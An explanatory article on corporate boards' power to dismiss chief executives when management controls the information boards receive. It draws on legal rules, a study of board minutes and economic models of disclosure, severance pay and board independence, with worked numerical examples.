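# Corporate boards' power to dismiss chief executives who control their information

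## What does a board know about the chief executive it can fire?

A company's shareholders elect a small board of directors to oversee its management. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the company with a staff of managers, while the directors meet several times a year to hear how the business is going and vote on the larger decisions. Most of what they hear comes from the chief executive or from managers whose careers depend on the chief executive. Dismissal is the board's strongest power, but the directors have to decide when to use it based largely on management's own account of events.

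### Who sits on the board and who briefs it

Most boards of US public companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025). In its yearly count for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) classes 86% of directors as independent, meaning that the company does not employ them and they have no material business tie to it. The chief executive is the only member who is not independent on 65% of these boards.

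A subordinate can hardly vote to fire the boss, which is a good reason for directors to be independent. But that independence also keeps them out of the company's daily business. The average S&P 500 chief executive has worked at the company for 19.9 years, while independent directors come from other careers and only visit.

Elections change a board slowly. Shareholders normally vote on candidates the board's own nominating committee has picked, and Spencer Stuart (2026) counted only 364 new independent directors on S&P 500 boards in 2026, or 0.7 per board, the lowest number since 2016. This slow turnover can help directors know the company. Directors who left in 2025 had served 11.6 years on average, compared with 8.1 years for departing chief executives, so a typical director has time to learn the business and to see more than one person run it.

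*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) reports that the median S&P 500 board met eight times in 2010. Committees meet separately, and the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, met 8.1 times on average in 2025. Before each meeting, the directors receive board papers that management has prepared, containing accounts, forecasts, progress reports and proposals that need a vote. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts. No auditor checks soft information, meaning judgements about a manager's competence and conduct that accounting figures do not contain, and this is much of what a board would want to know before it fired someone.

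The chair runs the meeting and has formal control over its agenda. In 2004 the chief executive was also the chair at 73% of S&P 500 companies. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39%, and 42% of boards had an independent chair, according to Spencer Stuart. This change has reduced chief executives' formal control over the agenda, but it has much less effect on what the board papers contain. An independent chair can set aside an hour to discuss the safety record, but the document directors read for that discussion still comes from management.

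The financial economist Michael Jensen gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993). He wrote that "the CEO almost always determines the agenda and the information given to the board", and that this severely limits how well even very able directors can evaluate the chief executive. He thought boardroom manners made this worse because directors valued courtesy over frankness. His example is John Hanley, the retired head of the chemical company Monsanto, who agreed to join a board on the condition that he could meet the company's general counsel and outside accountants. At the first board dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he had come as a director or as the chief executive, and Hanley quit within about a year.

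Jensen gives no figures to support his remark about information, and he was writing when one person usually served as both chair and chief executive (84% of S&P 500 companies still combined the posts in 1998). In a 2024 Spencer Stuart survey, 30% of chief executives said they were bringing other senior executives into board discussions more regularly. Directors at those companies hear from more people, but those people still work for the chief executive.

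### The legal power to remove

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference point. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board. The legal guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a cardinal precept that directors, not shareholders, manage the corporation. Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive therefore have to act through the directors. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove directors with or without cause, but that is a slow way to change a chief executive.

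Under Section 142, officers, including the chief executive, serve for the term that the bylaws or the board set, or until they resign or the company removes them. The section doesn't require the board to show grounds for removal, so a Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive for bad results or simply because the directors no longer trust what they hear. The employment contract may entitle the chief executive to severance pay, which makes the dismissal more expensive but doesn't limit the board's right to carry it out.

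Under the default voting rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so four votes can be enough on a board of ten if only six directors attend. Directors may act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so a board cannot dismiss an unwilling chief executive who is also a director by passing around a document for signature. The board also cannot vote a fellow director out, so a dismissed chief executive keeps the board seat until resignation, the end of the term or removal by shareholders. 88% of S&P 500 boards address this by requiring any director whose job changes to offer to resign.

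The law seldom stops a US board from dismissing its chief executive, but the lack of a replacement may. In a Spencer Stuart survey, 69% of nominating-committee chairs reported spending ten hours or less a year on succession, although 84% had an emergency plan or an interim successor in mind.

A US company has a one-tier board, which both advises management and monitors it. A German stock corporation has a two-tier structure, in which a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board oversees the managers and appoints them for terms of up to five years. *Dismissal, Resignation and Termination of the Board of Management of the AG*, a guide by the law firm Rose & Partner, explains that the supervisory board can cut a term short only for good cause. Good cause includes gross breach of duty and inability to manage the company properly. Shareholders cannot dismiss a manager themselves,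 but a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting also counts as good cause unless their reasons are plainly irrelevant.

A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive on a suspicion, but a German supervisory board without a shareholder vote behind it needs facts that would stand up if the manager went to court. The manager may be the person best placed to withhold those facts. However, employee representatives hold a third or half of the seats on some German supervisory boards, according to Rose & Partner's *Appointment and Dismissal of the AG Supervisory Board in Germany*. They can give the board information that doesn't pass through the manager, though they may not do so in practice.

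US law also affects how much directors have to check for themselves. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the subject is within their competence. *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a page on the open textbook site H2O, explains that the rule exists because directors cannot verify every detail they are given. Without it, few sensible people would agree to oversee a large company while meeting only eight times a year.

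However, the rule also means that a director who believes a false report and votes accordingly is not normally liable. The protection lapses when the reliance is not in good faith, for instance when the director knows that the report is wrong, and directors have a separate duty to see that the company has a reporting system. Within those limits, the law treats management's reports as the ordinary basis for a board's decisions, but the rule does nothing to make those reports accurate.

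### What happens in the room

Boards meet in private, so most research infers what directors do from public events such as a change of chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had something much better: detailed minutes, with the statements of each participant, from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake (nine of them wholly state-owned). For each company they took one year between 2007 and 2009. The material covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv read and coded all of it by hand, item by item, which gave 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates. (One passage of the paper swaps those two numbers, but the counts by topic add up this way.)

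The study tested two families of economic models. In "managerial" models, the board helps to choose what the company does. In "supervisory" models, the board watches the chief executive's results and decides whether to keep or replace them. The minutes fit the supervisory models better. On average across the companies, 67% of the items were supervisory, such as audits, contracts and financial reports. That figure slightly overstates how much the boards supervised, since 361 of the 1,696 supervisory items were formalities like approving the last meeting's minutes.

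When a decision was due, management gave the directors a single option in 99% of cases. Boards voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of decisions, and in only 1% of those on business matters. The abstract of the 2011 working paper and summaries of it give 3.3% instead, but in the paper's own tables that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of the journal version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), has the corrected 2.5%.

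Directors never voted on some large decisions. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with the candidates, picked one and then told the board about it as an update. The directors' only formal role was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

Even so, the boards asked for further information or a later update on an average of 8% of items, with a range across companies from 1% to 21%, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. These small rates add up over a meeting of about six items. In 63% of meetings, the directors did at least one of these things or declined to follow the chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors", meaning that they supervise management with some energy but do not dictate how it should run the company.

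How much directors learn from asking a question depends on who asks it and how far they push. Two of the companies wanted to fund early retirement for many employees, which would be expensive, and directors at both asked for the cost. At one, the chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire instead, and approved the plan only at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

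In the study's regressions, directors made fewer requests for information at meetings where a larger share of them were outsiders. A sample of eleven companies is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result does not fit the expectation that directors ask more simply because they come from outside.

The more serious difficulty is that minutes omit conversations between directors and the chief executive outside the meetings, and often don't show whether directors ever received the information they had requested. Votes also record only the end of a process. In two of the companies, the board thought the proposed budget was far too high. One chief executive had to come back with large cuts, and that vote counts as a disagreement. The other told the directors that their interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved his budget, which counts as agreement. The 2.5%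 figure cannot distinguish boards with timid directors from boards whose chief executives quietly drop any proposal they expect to lose.

Israeli state companies may not be typical. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned a fixed fee of $185 to $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. The authors would expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they also point out that researchers who interviewed directors of large US companies heard similar accounts of boards avoiding confrontation. The sample may even understate the problem elsewhere, because the law barred chief executives from sitting on these boards, though they attended virtually every meeting.

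The study's most useful evidence on the power to dismiss comes from the four companies, out of eleven, that replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. In at least two cases, the board had pushed the chief executive out, although the departure could have passed for voluntary. Researchers usually identify dismissals, which they call forced turnovers, from press reports, the person's age and the notice given, and that method would have missed these two. Four departures are too few to estimate the size of the undercount in general, but they show that boards can use the power without leaving a public trace.

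One of the two cases shows how directors learned enough about their chief executive. The young chief executive was good at launching and funding projects but poor at daily operations and dealing with employees. The board regularly received operational indicators, which deteriorated, and at some point the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors took many more months to agree that they had the wrong person. Several of them told the chief executive, who then found a good job elsewhere. The company announced the move and thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution.

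The board did eventually act, but it relied on information from the chief executive. Management had reported the indicators at first, so the directors could watch the decline and later notice that the reports had stopped. If management had never reported the indicators, or had inflated them, the same directors with the same legal power would have had much less to go on. How useful is the power to dismiss a chief executive who also supplies the evidence the board must judge them by?

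## What is the power to dismiss worth when information is poor?

Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, compare a board's power to dismiss a chief executive to a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Someone who owns a share and a put keeps the gain if the share rises and can sell at the agreed price if it falls. Similarly, a board can keep a chief executive who turns out well and replace one who turns out badly. But the board can't look up a chief executive's ability the way a shareholder can look up a share price. It has to infer that ability from evidence, and the option is worthless if no evidence could change the directors' minds.

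### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive has a 0.7 probability of being good and a 0.3 probability of being bad. The company is worth 100 under a good chief executive and 40 under a bad one. Under a replacement, it would be worth 72 after the costs of the change.

With no evidence, the board expects the incumbent to deliver 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. That is better than 72, so the board keeps the incumbent, as it would without the power to dismiss, and the power therefore adds nothing.

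With perfect evidence, the board replaces every bad chief executive and keeps every good one. This raises the company's value from 40 to 72 in 30% of cases, so the power to dismiss adds 0.3 × 32 = 9.6, which is the most it can add with any evidence.

Real boards are somewhere in between. They get warnings, such as a lost customer or the sudden resignation of a finance director, and good chief executives have those too. Suppose a warning appears for a share *h* of bad chief executives and a share *f* of good ones. A board that dismisses on every warning gains 32 when the chief executive is bad and loses 28 when the chief executive is good, so on average the power adds:

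0.3 × 32 × *h* − 0.7 × 28 × *f* = 9.6*h* − 19.6*f*

False alarms count for about twice as much as correct warnings here, mainly because good chief executives are more common. A warning is therefore worth acting on only if it is at least 2.04 times as likely under a bad chief executive as under a good one. If warnings catch half of bad chief executives (*h* = 0.5) and wrongly flag a fifth of good ones (*f* = 0.2), a warning is 2.5 times as likely under a bad one. It is then worth acting on, but the power to dismiss adds only 0.88, less than a tenth of its value under perfect evidence.

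Now suppose that bad chief executives suppress one warning in five. *h* drops to 0.4, and acting on a warning loses the company 0.08 on average. After a warning, a rational board that knew about the suppression would put the chance of a bad chief executive at 46%, value the incumbent at 72.3 and do nothing. The power to dismiss is again worth zero, even though four-fifths of the warnings about bad chief executives still reach the directors.

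The value of the power to dismiss depends heavily on which chief executives hide warnings. If good and bad chief executives alike hid one warning in five, a warning would be as reliable as before, and the value of the power would fall only from 0.88 to 0.70. When mostly bad chief executives hide warnings, the board misses some cases and also has less reason to believe the warnings it receives.

The example is designed to put the board close to the point of indifference. If only one good chief executive in ten set off a false alarm, the power to dismiss would be worth 2.84, and still 1.88 after the suppression. Some tampering can therefore leave a fairly reliable warning useful, but may make one with many false alarms useless.

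Real directors may also act on a warning they should ignore. In *Biased Monitors*, Hermalin (2017) studies boards that commit the base-rate fallacy by neglecting how common good and bad chief executives were to begin with. In the example, such a board might reason that warnings are twice as common under bad chief executives, conclude that this one has a two-thirds chance of being bad, and dismiss the executive, forgetting that 70% were good at the start. Hermalin finds that this bias can hurt firms but can also help them.

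### Noise and the bar for dismissal

The same logic holds when ability and evidence vary by degrees. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out a model in which ability follows a bell curve around an average of zero, and the board sees a signal *s* equal to the chief executive's true ability plus a random error. Since part of any bad signal is probably just bad luck, the board should shrink it towards the average:

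estimated ability = *s* × *η* / (*τ* + *η*)

Here *τ* is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the bell curve of ability, and *η* is the precision of the signal. If replacing the chief executive costs *r*, the board should do so only when this estimate falls below −*r*. As the signal gets noisier, *η* approaches zero, and no result is bad enough to justify a dismissal.

Suppose we measure everything in standard deviations of ability, and the cost of replacement and the typical error in the signal both equal one. The board should then dismiss when the signal falls two units below average, which happens to about 8% of chief executives. If the typical error doubles, the signal has to fall five units below average, and only about 1.3% are dismissed. The value of the option to dismiss falls by more than 90%, from 0.025 to 0.002.

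A poorly informed board can dismiss fewer chief executives than a well-informed one, even when its chief executives are no better and its directors are just as willing to act. A low dismissal rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the directors may be either timid or badly informed.

Hermalin and Weisbach prove that, leaving pay aside, a more precise signal makes the company more valuable. But it also raises the risk of dismissal, and a chief executive who would lose status or income if dismissed will want more pay in return. In the simplest version of their model, the company is therefore best off with either the most precise signal available or the least precise one. In the second case, shareholders might rationally accept a board that learns little.

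Poor information also affects whom a board hires. In *Trends in Corporate Governance* (Hermalin 2003), the gain from a signal depends on how likely it is to change the board's decision about whether to keep the chief executive, so the gain is largest when the board knows little about that person. The board can take a chance on an outsider because it can dismiss one who turns out badly. An inside candidate therefore has to look strictly better than an outsider to be hired, and more diligent boards are more willing to choose the outsider. A board that expects to learn nothing after hiring has no such reason to prefer a less known candidate, because it could not tell whether the choice had been a mistake.

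### Why success buys a less independent board

So far the quality of the evidence has been a given. In the best-known model of the subject, by Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, the chief executive can influence how hard the board looks. The authors' 2017 restatement gives the order of events:

1. A new chief executive starts work. Everyone shares the same prior belief about the chief executive's ability.
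2. The first earnings come in. The board revises its belief and may replace the chief executive.
3. The board and the chief executive bargain over pay and over who will fill vacant board seats. If they fail to agree, the board hires a replacement and bargains again.
4. The new board decides how intensely to monitor, which means choosing the probability that it will obtain a second, private signal about ability. More monitoring costs the directors more effort.
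5. If the signal arrives, the board revises its belief again and keeps or dismisses the chief executive.
6. The second earnings come in, and their expected size equals the ability of whoever is then in charge.

In the model, directors are less independent the more burdensome they find monitoring. A director who has no business tie to the company but plays golf with the chief executive every week could be independent under a stock exchange's rules but much less so in the model.

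The first earnings can lead the board to dismiss the chief executive at once. To keep the job, the incumbent has to look better than an average replacement by some margin, because a newcomer's ability is less certain and the option to dismiss a newcomer is worth more. A chief executive who does look that much better is also hard to replace, and can use this in the bargaining.

Such a chief executive would certainly ask for more pay. In the model, the chief executive also gets a private benefit from staying in office, such as power or prestige. After good first results, the board will dismiss the chief executive only if it receives a second signal. A board that finds monitoring more burdensome is less likely to obtain that signal, so the chief executive also wants directors of that sort.

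The existing directors would rather not agree, since they think their own level of vigilance is right, but a small departure from that level does them little harm. Halving a small concession on vigilance reduces the harm to them by about three-quarters, whereas halving a pay rise only halves its cost. The board therefore prefers giving way a little on new directors to paying more. A chief executive who is only slightly better than a replacement gets a somewhat less independent board, and one who is much better also gets higher pay. In the model, every chief executive who keeps the job after the first results ends up with a less independent board than before.

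These negotiations may be "implicit or explicit", according to the 1998 abstract. A nominating committee that avoids candidates whom a valued chief executive would dislike makes much the same concession as it would in an explicit deal.

### What the model predicts, and how well it fits

The model predicts that poor results make dismissal more likely, especially when the board is more independent, and that independence falls after good results and over a chief executive's tenure. The board also monitors a long-serving chief executive less because its opinion is firmer and a further signal is less likely to change it. The risk of dismissal is therefore highest early in a chief executive's tenure and falls with each good year.

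This is sensible if ability never changes, as the model assumes. But if a chief executive loses touch with the business or starts to break rules after ten good years, the directors will already be paying less attention when they need to pay more.

The board also chooses to monitor less when the signal is less precise, since whatever it might find is less likely to justify a dismissal. Poor information is therefore partly self-reinforcing, because directors who expect to learn little make less effort to learn.

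The best evidence on how boards change comes from *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019), which followed companies from 1920 to 2011. Board independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and fell as their tenure grew, faster after strong performance. Chief executives were also more likely to become chair the longer they served. These findings fit the bargaining explanation well, though Graham and colleagues add that other results suggest bargaining models miss something important.

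Earlier findings were more mixed. Adams and colleagues cite one study that found longer-serving chief executives had less independent boards, and another that found no statistically significant link between independence and tenure. In *Board Dynamics*, Lee (2014) tried to explain why the pattern was hard to detect. Using US companies from 1998 to 2006, he estimated a model in which boards choose their own composition, and found that differences in chief executives' ability explained less than half of the variation in independence. The link was large for weak chief executives but small on average, and weak chief executives tend to lose their jobs before researchers can observe them for long.

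Lee's model offers another explanation for the link. When a chief executive is weak, the directors without personal ties to that person push for more outsiders to make a dismissal easier. The board then becomes more independent because it is preparing to act, and a successful chief executive may have a less independent board because nobody saw a need to strengthen it. Both explanations may be true, but the chief executive weakens the board on purpose only in the bargaining explanation.

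### Directors who keep their doubts to themselves

Hermalin and Weisbach treat the board as one person. A real board has perhaps ten members, who may each know something different. Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, models directors who each receive a private signal about the chief executive. A director who reveals a bad signal and turns out to be in the minority risks losing their seat.

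That risk means a director needs stronger evidence before speaking up. Suppose a director puts the benefit of a successful dismissal at 10 and the harm of losing the seat at 30. Speaking up is then worthwhile only if the director thinks there is a more than 75% chance that the others will agree. A mildly bad signal will rarely justify that much confidence, so the director will usually stay silent.

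The earlier example shows how much value this silence can destroy. After the suppression, a warning appeared for 40% of bad chief executives and 20% of good ones, and a single warning was just too weak to justify dismissal. Suppose two directors can each receive such a warning, with independent errors. If both receive one and compare notes, the chance that the chief executive is bad rises to 63%, the incumbent is worth only about 62, and the board should dismiss. Acting whenever both have a warning adds 0.75, which recovers most of the 0.88 that the suppression destroyed. But if each director waits for the other to speak first, the board keeps the chief executive, as it would if neither had received a warning.

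*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2018) reaches a similar result with votes. In its model, a chief executive who survives a vote can penalize the directors who voted for dismissal. The board may therefore keep an incompetent chief executive even when most of its members have unfavorable private information. This makes a unanimous vote of confidence weaker evidence of directors' private views than it appears, and the same is true of the low rate of open dissent in the Israeli minutes.

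### Whose signal is it?

In all these models, the chief executive does not control what the directors' evidence shows, though that evidence may be noisy, hard to obtain or awkward to share. This is clearest in Hermalin and Weisbach, where the board may receive its own signal, centred on the chief executive's true ability. The more effort the board makes, the more likely it is to receive the signal. The chief executive can make the directors look less often by influencing who sits on the board, but cannot change what they see.

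That assumption does not hold when the chief executive controls the evidence. In the worked example, a bad chief executive would help determine *h*, so it would no longer be a general fact about warnings. More intense monitoring might then just mean reading more of management's papers, and replacing the chief executive's friends with stern outsiders would make the board more willing to dismiss without giving it a better reason to. Other economists have modelled a chief executive who holds the information and decides how much of it to pass on, knowing that the board may use it as grounds for dismissal.

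## Why do chief executives hide bad news from the board?

A chief executive usually sees a bad forecast before the directors do. Reporting it may get the chief executive fired, while withholding it probably won't, at least for a while. *Keeping the Board in the Dark* (Inderst and Mueller, 2005) presents an economic model of this choice. Its directors want what is best for shareholders, but they can only act on what the chief executive tells them. Unlike the board in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, they cannot get more evidence by trying harder.

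The model starts when the board hires a chief executive whose fit with the company is still unknown. The contract sets severance pay for a chief executive who is replaced, and pay for one who stays that depends on what the company turns out to be worth. The chief executive then works hard or shirks, and only shirking brings private benefits. Afterward, the chief executive alone sees a signal of what the company will be worth if they stay. The signal may concern their own fit or the strategy the board hired them to carry out. The board hears the chief executive's report and decides whether to replace them.

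Expected pay from staying rises with the signal while severance pay is fixed, so there is a single cut-off signal *θ\** at which the two are equal:

E[*w*(*s*) | *θ\**] = *W*

Here *w*(*s*) is the chief executive's pay if the company ends up worth *s*, *W* is severance pay, and the left-hand side is the average pay the chief executive can expect after seeing *θ\**. Below the cut-off, the chief executive does better by admitting the bad news and leaving with the severance pay. Above it, the chief executive withholds any information that might alarm the directors.

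Shareholders are better off replacing the chief executive when the signal falls below the point at which the company is worth as much under the incumbent as under a replacement. Even under the best contract the board can offer, the chief executive prefers to stay at some signals below that point. In those cases, the chief executive keeps the job by withholding facts that would lead the board to dismiss them. Inderst and Mueller call this information-based entrenchment.

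### Paying for effort creates the wish to stay

In this model, the chief executive wants to stay for the pay, not out of any special love of power. The board cannot remove that wish without also removing the executive's reason to work.

If the job and the severance package paid the same, a chief executive could shirk, enjoy the private benefits of doing so, get dismissed and be no worse off. To prevent this, the job has to pay more than the severance package on average, by enough to make up for the private benefits that a hard-working chief executive gives up. But that extra pay also makes the chief executive want to keep the job, even when a replacement would do somewhat better.

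Severance pay is expensive for the same reason. When the board learns that prospects are poor, it cannot tell whether the chief executive was a bad fit or never tried, so a shirker collects the same package as someone who worked hard and was unlucky. If the board adds $1 million to severance pay, it must also add $1 million to expected pay in the job, or shirking becomes attractive. The chief executive is then $1 million better off whether or not the board dismisses them. In the model, the chief executive's rent, meaning pay beyond what the person needs to do the work, equals the severance pay.

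By choosing which results to reward, the board can reduce the severance pay needed to get a chief executive with poor prospects to speak up and leave. Suppose a chief executive with good prospects has a 50% chance of an excellent result and a 40% chance of a fair one, while one with poor prospects has chances of 10% and 30%. A bonus of 10 for an excellent result alone is worth 5 on average when prospects are good and 1 when they are poor. A bonus of 5.56 for either a fair or an excellent result is also worth 5 when prospects are good, but 2.22 when they are poor, so the board would have to offer more than twice as much severance pay.

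Taken to its limit, this logic gives the chief executive nothing if the company's value ends up below some threshold, and the whole value if it ends up above. A chief executive on those terms would be tempted to inflate the reported value to just over the threshold. Inderst and Mueller therefore also consider a chief executive who can inflate the value at a personal cost of *γ* for each extra dollar. The best contract that prevents this works like a stock option, paying nothing below the threshold and a share *γ* of any value above it. In this model, better accounting raises the cost of inflating the value, so the board can offer a steeper option and needs less severance pay to get the same soft information from the chief executive, even though audited accounts contain little of it.

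The published version, *CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010), emphasizes steep incentive pay more than severance pay. Such pay makes staying unattractive to a chief executive who expects poor results, which may be better than simply rewarding departure.

### An illustration with two outcomes

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how much honesty costs. The company will be worth 100 if the chief executive succeeds and nothing otherwise. After working hard, the chief executive privately learns the chance of success, *p*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A replacement would make the company worth 50, so replacing the chief executive is efficient when *p* is below 0.5. Hard work costs the chief executive 2, and a chief executive who shirks has no chance of success. The board keeps any chief executive who reports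 no bad news.

Suppose the board wants to hear about every *p* below a cut-off *c*, and offers severance pay *W* and a bonus *b* for success. At the cut-off, staying and leaving must be worth the same to the chief executive, so *W* = *bc*. Above it, the chief executive gains *b*(*p* − *c*) by staying. Averaged over all possible values of *p*, this gain is *b*(1 − *c*)²/2, which must equal 2, the cost of hard work. The board therefore needs a bonus of 4/(1 − *c*)² and severance pay of *c* times that bonus.

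If *c* is below 0.5, the board wrongly keeps every chief executive whose chance of success lies between *c* and 0.5. The average loss is 50(0.5 − *c*)².

| Cut-off *c* | Bonus | Severance pay | Loss from hidden bad news | Loss plus severance pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 4.50 | 5.75 |
| 0.33 | 8.91 | 2.94 | 1.45 | 4.39 |
| 0.4 | 11.11 | 4.44 | 0.50 | 4.94 |
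| 0.5 | 16.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

The board pays severance only when it dismisses a chief executive, but the last column includes it in full because the chief executive receives the rent either way, through the severance package or through the larger bonus.

The board does best near *c* = 0.33, where about a sixth of all chief executives hide bad news and keep a job they should lose. To hear all the bad news, the board would have to raise severance pay from 2.94 to 8 to avoid a loss of 1.45. The cases nearest to 0.5 are the least worth paying for, because the incumbent is almost as good as a replacement. Inderst and Mueller prove more generally that the best contract always leaves some bad news hidden.

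Without severance pay, the power to dismiss adds no value here, because no chief executive ever reports a reason to use it. If the board had full information at no cost, this power would raise the company's average value by 12.5. With the best contract, it adds about 8.1 after subtracting what the board pays for information and the value lost when information stays hidden.

If the directors could see *p* for themselves, they would not need to offer severance pay, and the comparable cost would fall from 4.39 to about 0.04. The small remaining cost arises because a board that saves a bonus by dismissing a chief executive is a little too quick to do it. In the general model of *CEO Replacement under Private Information*, Inderst and Müller (2009) also find that there are too few dismissals when only the chief executive has the information and too many when only the board has it.

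The illustration also shows that a well-meant change to pay can leave directors hearing less bad news. If the board raised the bonus from 8.91 to 15 and left severance pay alone, the cut-off would fall from 0.33 to about 0.2. Capping severance pay at 1.25 would also lower the cut-off to 0.2. The chief executive would then earn less, but shareholders would be worse off by 1.36. This is Inderst and Mueller's answer to critics who call severance pay a reward for failure. They agree that it is one, but argue that the board is also paying to find out about the failure.

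Weak governance raises the severance pay needed to get a chief executive to disclose bad news. If shirking were worth 4 to the chief executive instead of 2, perhaps because nobody checked the use of the company jet, the best cut-off would fall to about 0.26 and severance pay would rise to 3.7. Generous severance at a poorly governed company is therefore weak evidence that the directors are giving money away, because they may be paying more to a chief executive who gains more from hiding bad news.

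### What severance pay cannot buy

Severance pay is common, but this doesn't show that directors get information in return for it. Inderst and Mueller cite a legal study of US chief executives' contracts in which more than 93% provided for severance, most often at two years' salary. Boards may offer it for many reasons, such as insuring an executive against a risky move.

In the model, a chief executive who conceals a bad signal and then fails only misses out on a bonus. If discovery also brought a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, the board could get the same disclosure with less severance pay. But many people enjoy running a company, and they would need more severance pay to risk losing the job. In the illustration, a chief executive who valued the office at 5 would need 5 more to reveal the same news.

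A more serious limit of severance pay is that it can make it easier for a chief executive to admit bad luck or a poor fit, but not wrongdoing, which a board needs to hear about at least as much. Ling (2012) explains in *Ex Ante Severance Agreements and Timely Disclosures of Bad News* that a typical agreement pays when the company dismisses a chief executive without "cause", and that contracts commonly define cause to include wilful misconduct. A chief executive dismissed after admitting that the strategy is failing therefore receives the package, while one who admits to falsifying the accounts may lose both the job and the package.

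### Boards that pay too much for the truth

The analysis so far assumes that the board keeps to the contract it signed. But once the chief executive has done the work and seen the signal, the directors have a reason to offer more severance pay, because they no longer have to balance it against effort. In the illustration, a board that had promised 2.94 would now gain about 0.9 by raising the offer to 4.1, which would lead the chief executive to disclose bad news up to a cut-off of 0.46.

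A chief executive who expects this "golden handshake" has less reason to work hard. The average gain from keeping the job falls to about 1.3, which doesn't make up for the effort of hard work, valued at 2. The board therefore has to start with a larger bonus. In the illustration, it ends up with a bonus of 12.9, severance pay of 5.7 and a cut-off of 0.44. It hears more bad news than the board in the table's middle row, but the loss and severance pay total 5.9 instead of 4.4.

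Laux (2008), in *Board Independence and CEO Turnover*, concludes that shareholders are better off if the board lacks some independence. In his model, too, the chief executive has private information about his ability that the board needs. A fully independent board cannot commit itself not to renegotiate, and it removes weak chief executives more actively than is good for shareholders overall. The more eager the board is to act on bad news, the more the chief executive can demand for revealing it. Directors who are reluctant to dismiss him have less reason to offer better terms.

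How much this matters depends on how hard it is to motivate the chief executive. In an earlier working paper, Laux found that independent boards are most valuable to shareholders when this incentive problem is mild, and dependent boards when it is severe. The argument does not justify filling a board with the chief executive's friends, because they might not act even on the worst news.

Inderst and Müller suggest almost the opposite remedy. They think a board could make its promise credible by requiring a compensation committee with independent members to approve any change in pay, and that fear of bad publicity could help too. The disagreement is partly over whether independence makes directors eager to dismiss, as in Laux's model, or helps them refuse a costly settlement, as Inderst and Müller suggest. It may do both. Boards don't seem to be very good at sticking to agreed terms, since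 Ling cites earlier research in which departing chief executives received more than their agreements specified.

Laux's model predicts that as boards become more independent, chief executives will lose their jobs more often and get larger severance packages and option grants. Several of these trends did occur together in the United States, where the average chief executive's yearly option grant rose from about $155,000 in 1980 to more than $1.2 million in 1994. But the trends by themselves don't show that Laux's explanation is right, because other explanations also fit. Inderst and Mueller point to deregulation and new technology, which made companies more likely to need a new strategy and a new leader. In their model, boards in less stable industries pay more to learn sooner that change is needed.

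A more recent draft, Lyman's (2025) *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, gives a reason to doubt that board independence matters much either way. It estimates a model in which boards gradually learn a chief executive's quality but find replacing one costly. In the model, independence hardly changes chief executives' entrenchment, and removing entrenchment altogether would cut their average pay by 9.1%. However, entrenchment in this model comes from the cost of replacing a chief executive, so the 9.1% does not measure what shareholders lose when one hides bad news.

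### Chief executives who hide good news

Private information can also lead to too many dismissals, according to a model in Meng's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2024). All chief executives in the model are equally able, so replacing one after a project has started never improves the company's prospects. The board may still want to commit to doing so.

The chief executive first puts effort into finding a project and privately learns how good it is. Somebody then has to carry it out, which takes less effort if the project is good. This tempts a chief executive with a good project to sandbag, Meng's term for describing it as difficult so that the board will offer a larger bonus for making it work.

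The board can try to get honest reports by offering a choice of contracts. A chief executive who reports a good project gets a lower fixed wage and a larger bonus than one who reports a poor project. But even the smaller bonus has to be large enough to make someone work hard on a poor project, and the fixed wage cannot fall below a certain floor. A chief executive with a good project may therefore earn far more than was needed to make the search for a project worthwhile.

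Dismissing anyone who reports a poor project removes part of this cost. The departing chief executive gets severance pay but no bonus, so the board no longer has to set the bonus for good projects above another bonus. Meng points out in a seminar abstract for *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* that dismissal also adds a cost, because the replacement who takes over the project will also earn more than the bare minimum. When the savings exceed this added cost, the board should commit in advance to dismissing chief executives more often than will seem sensible afterwards.

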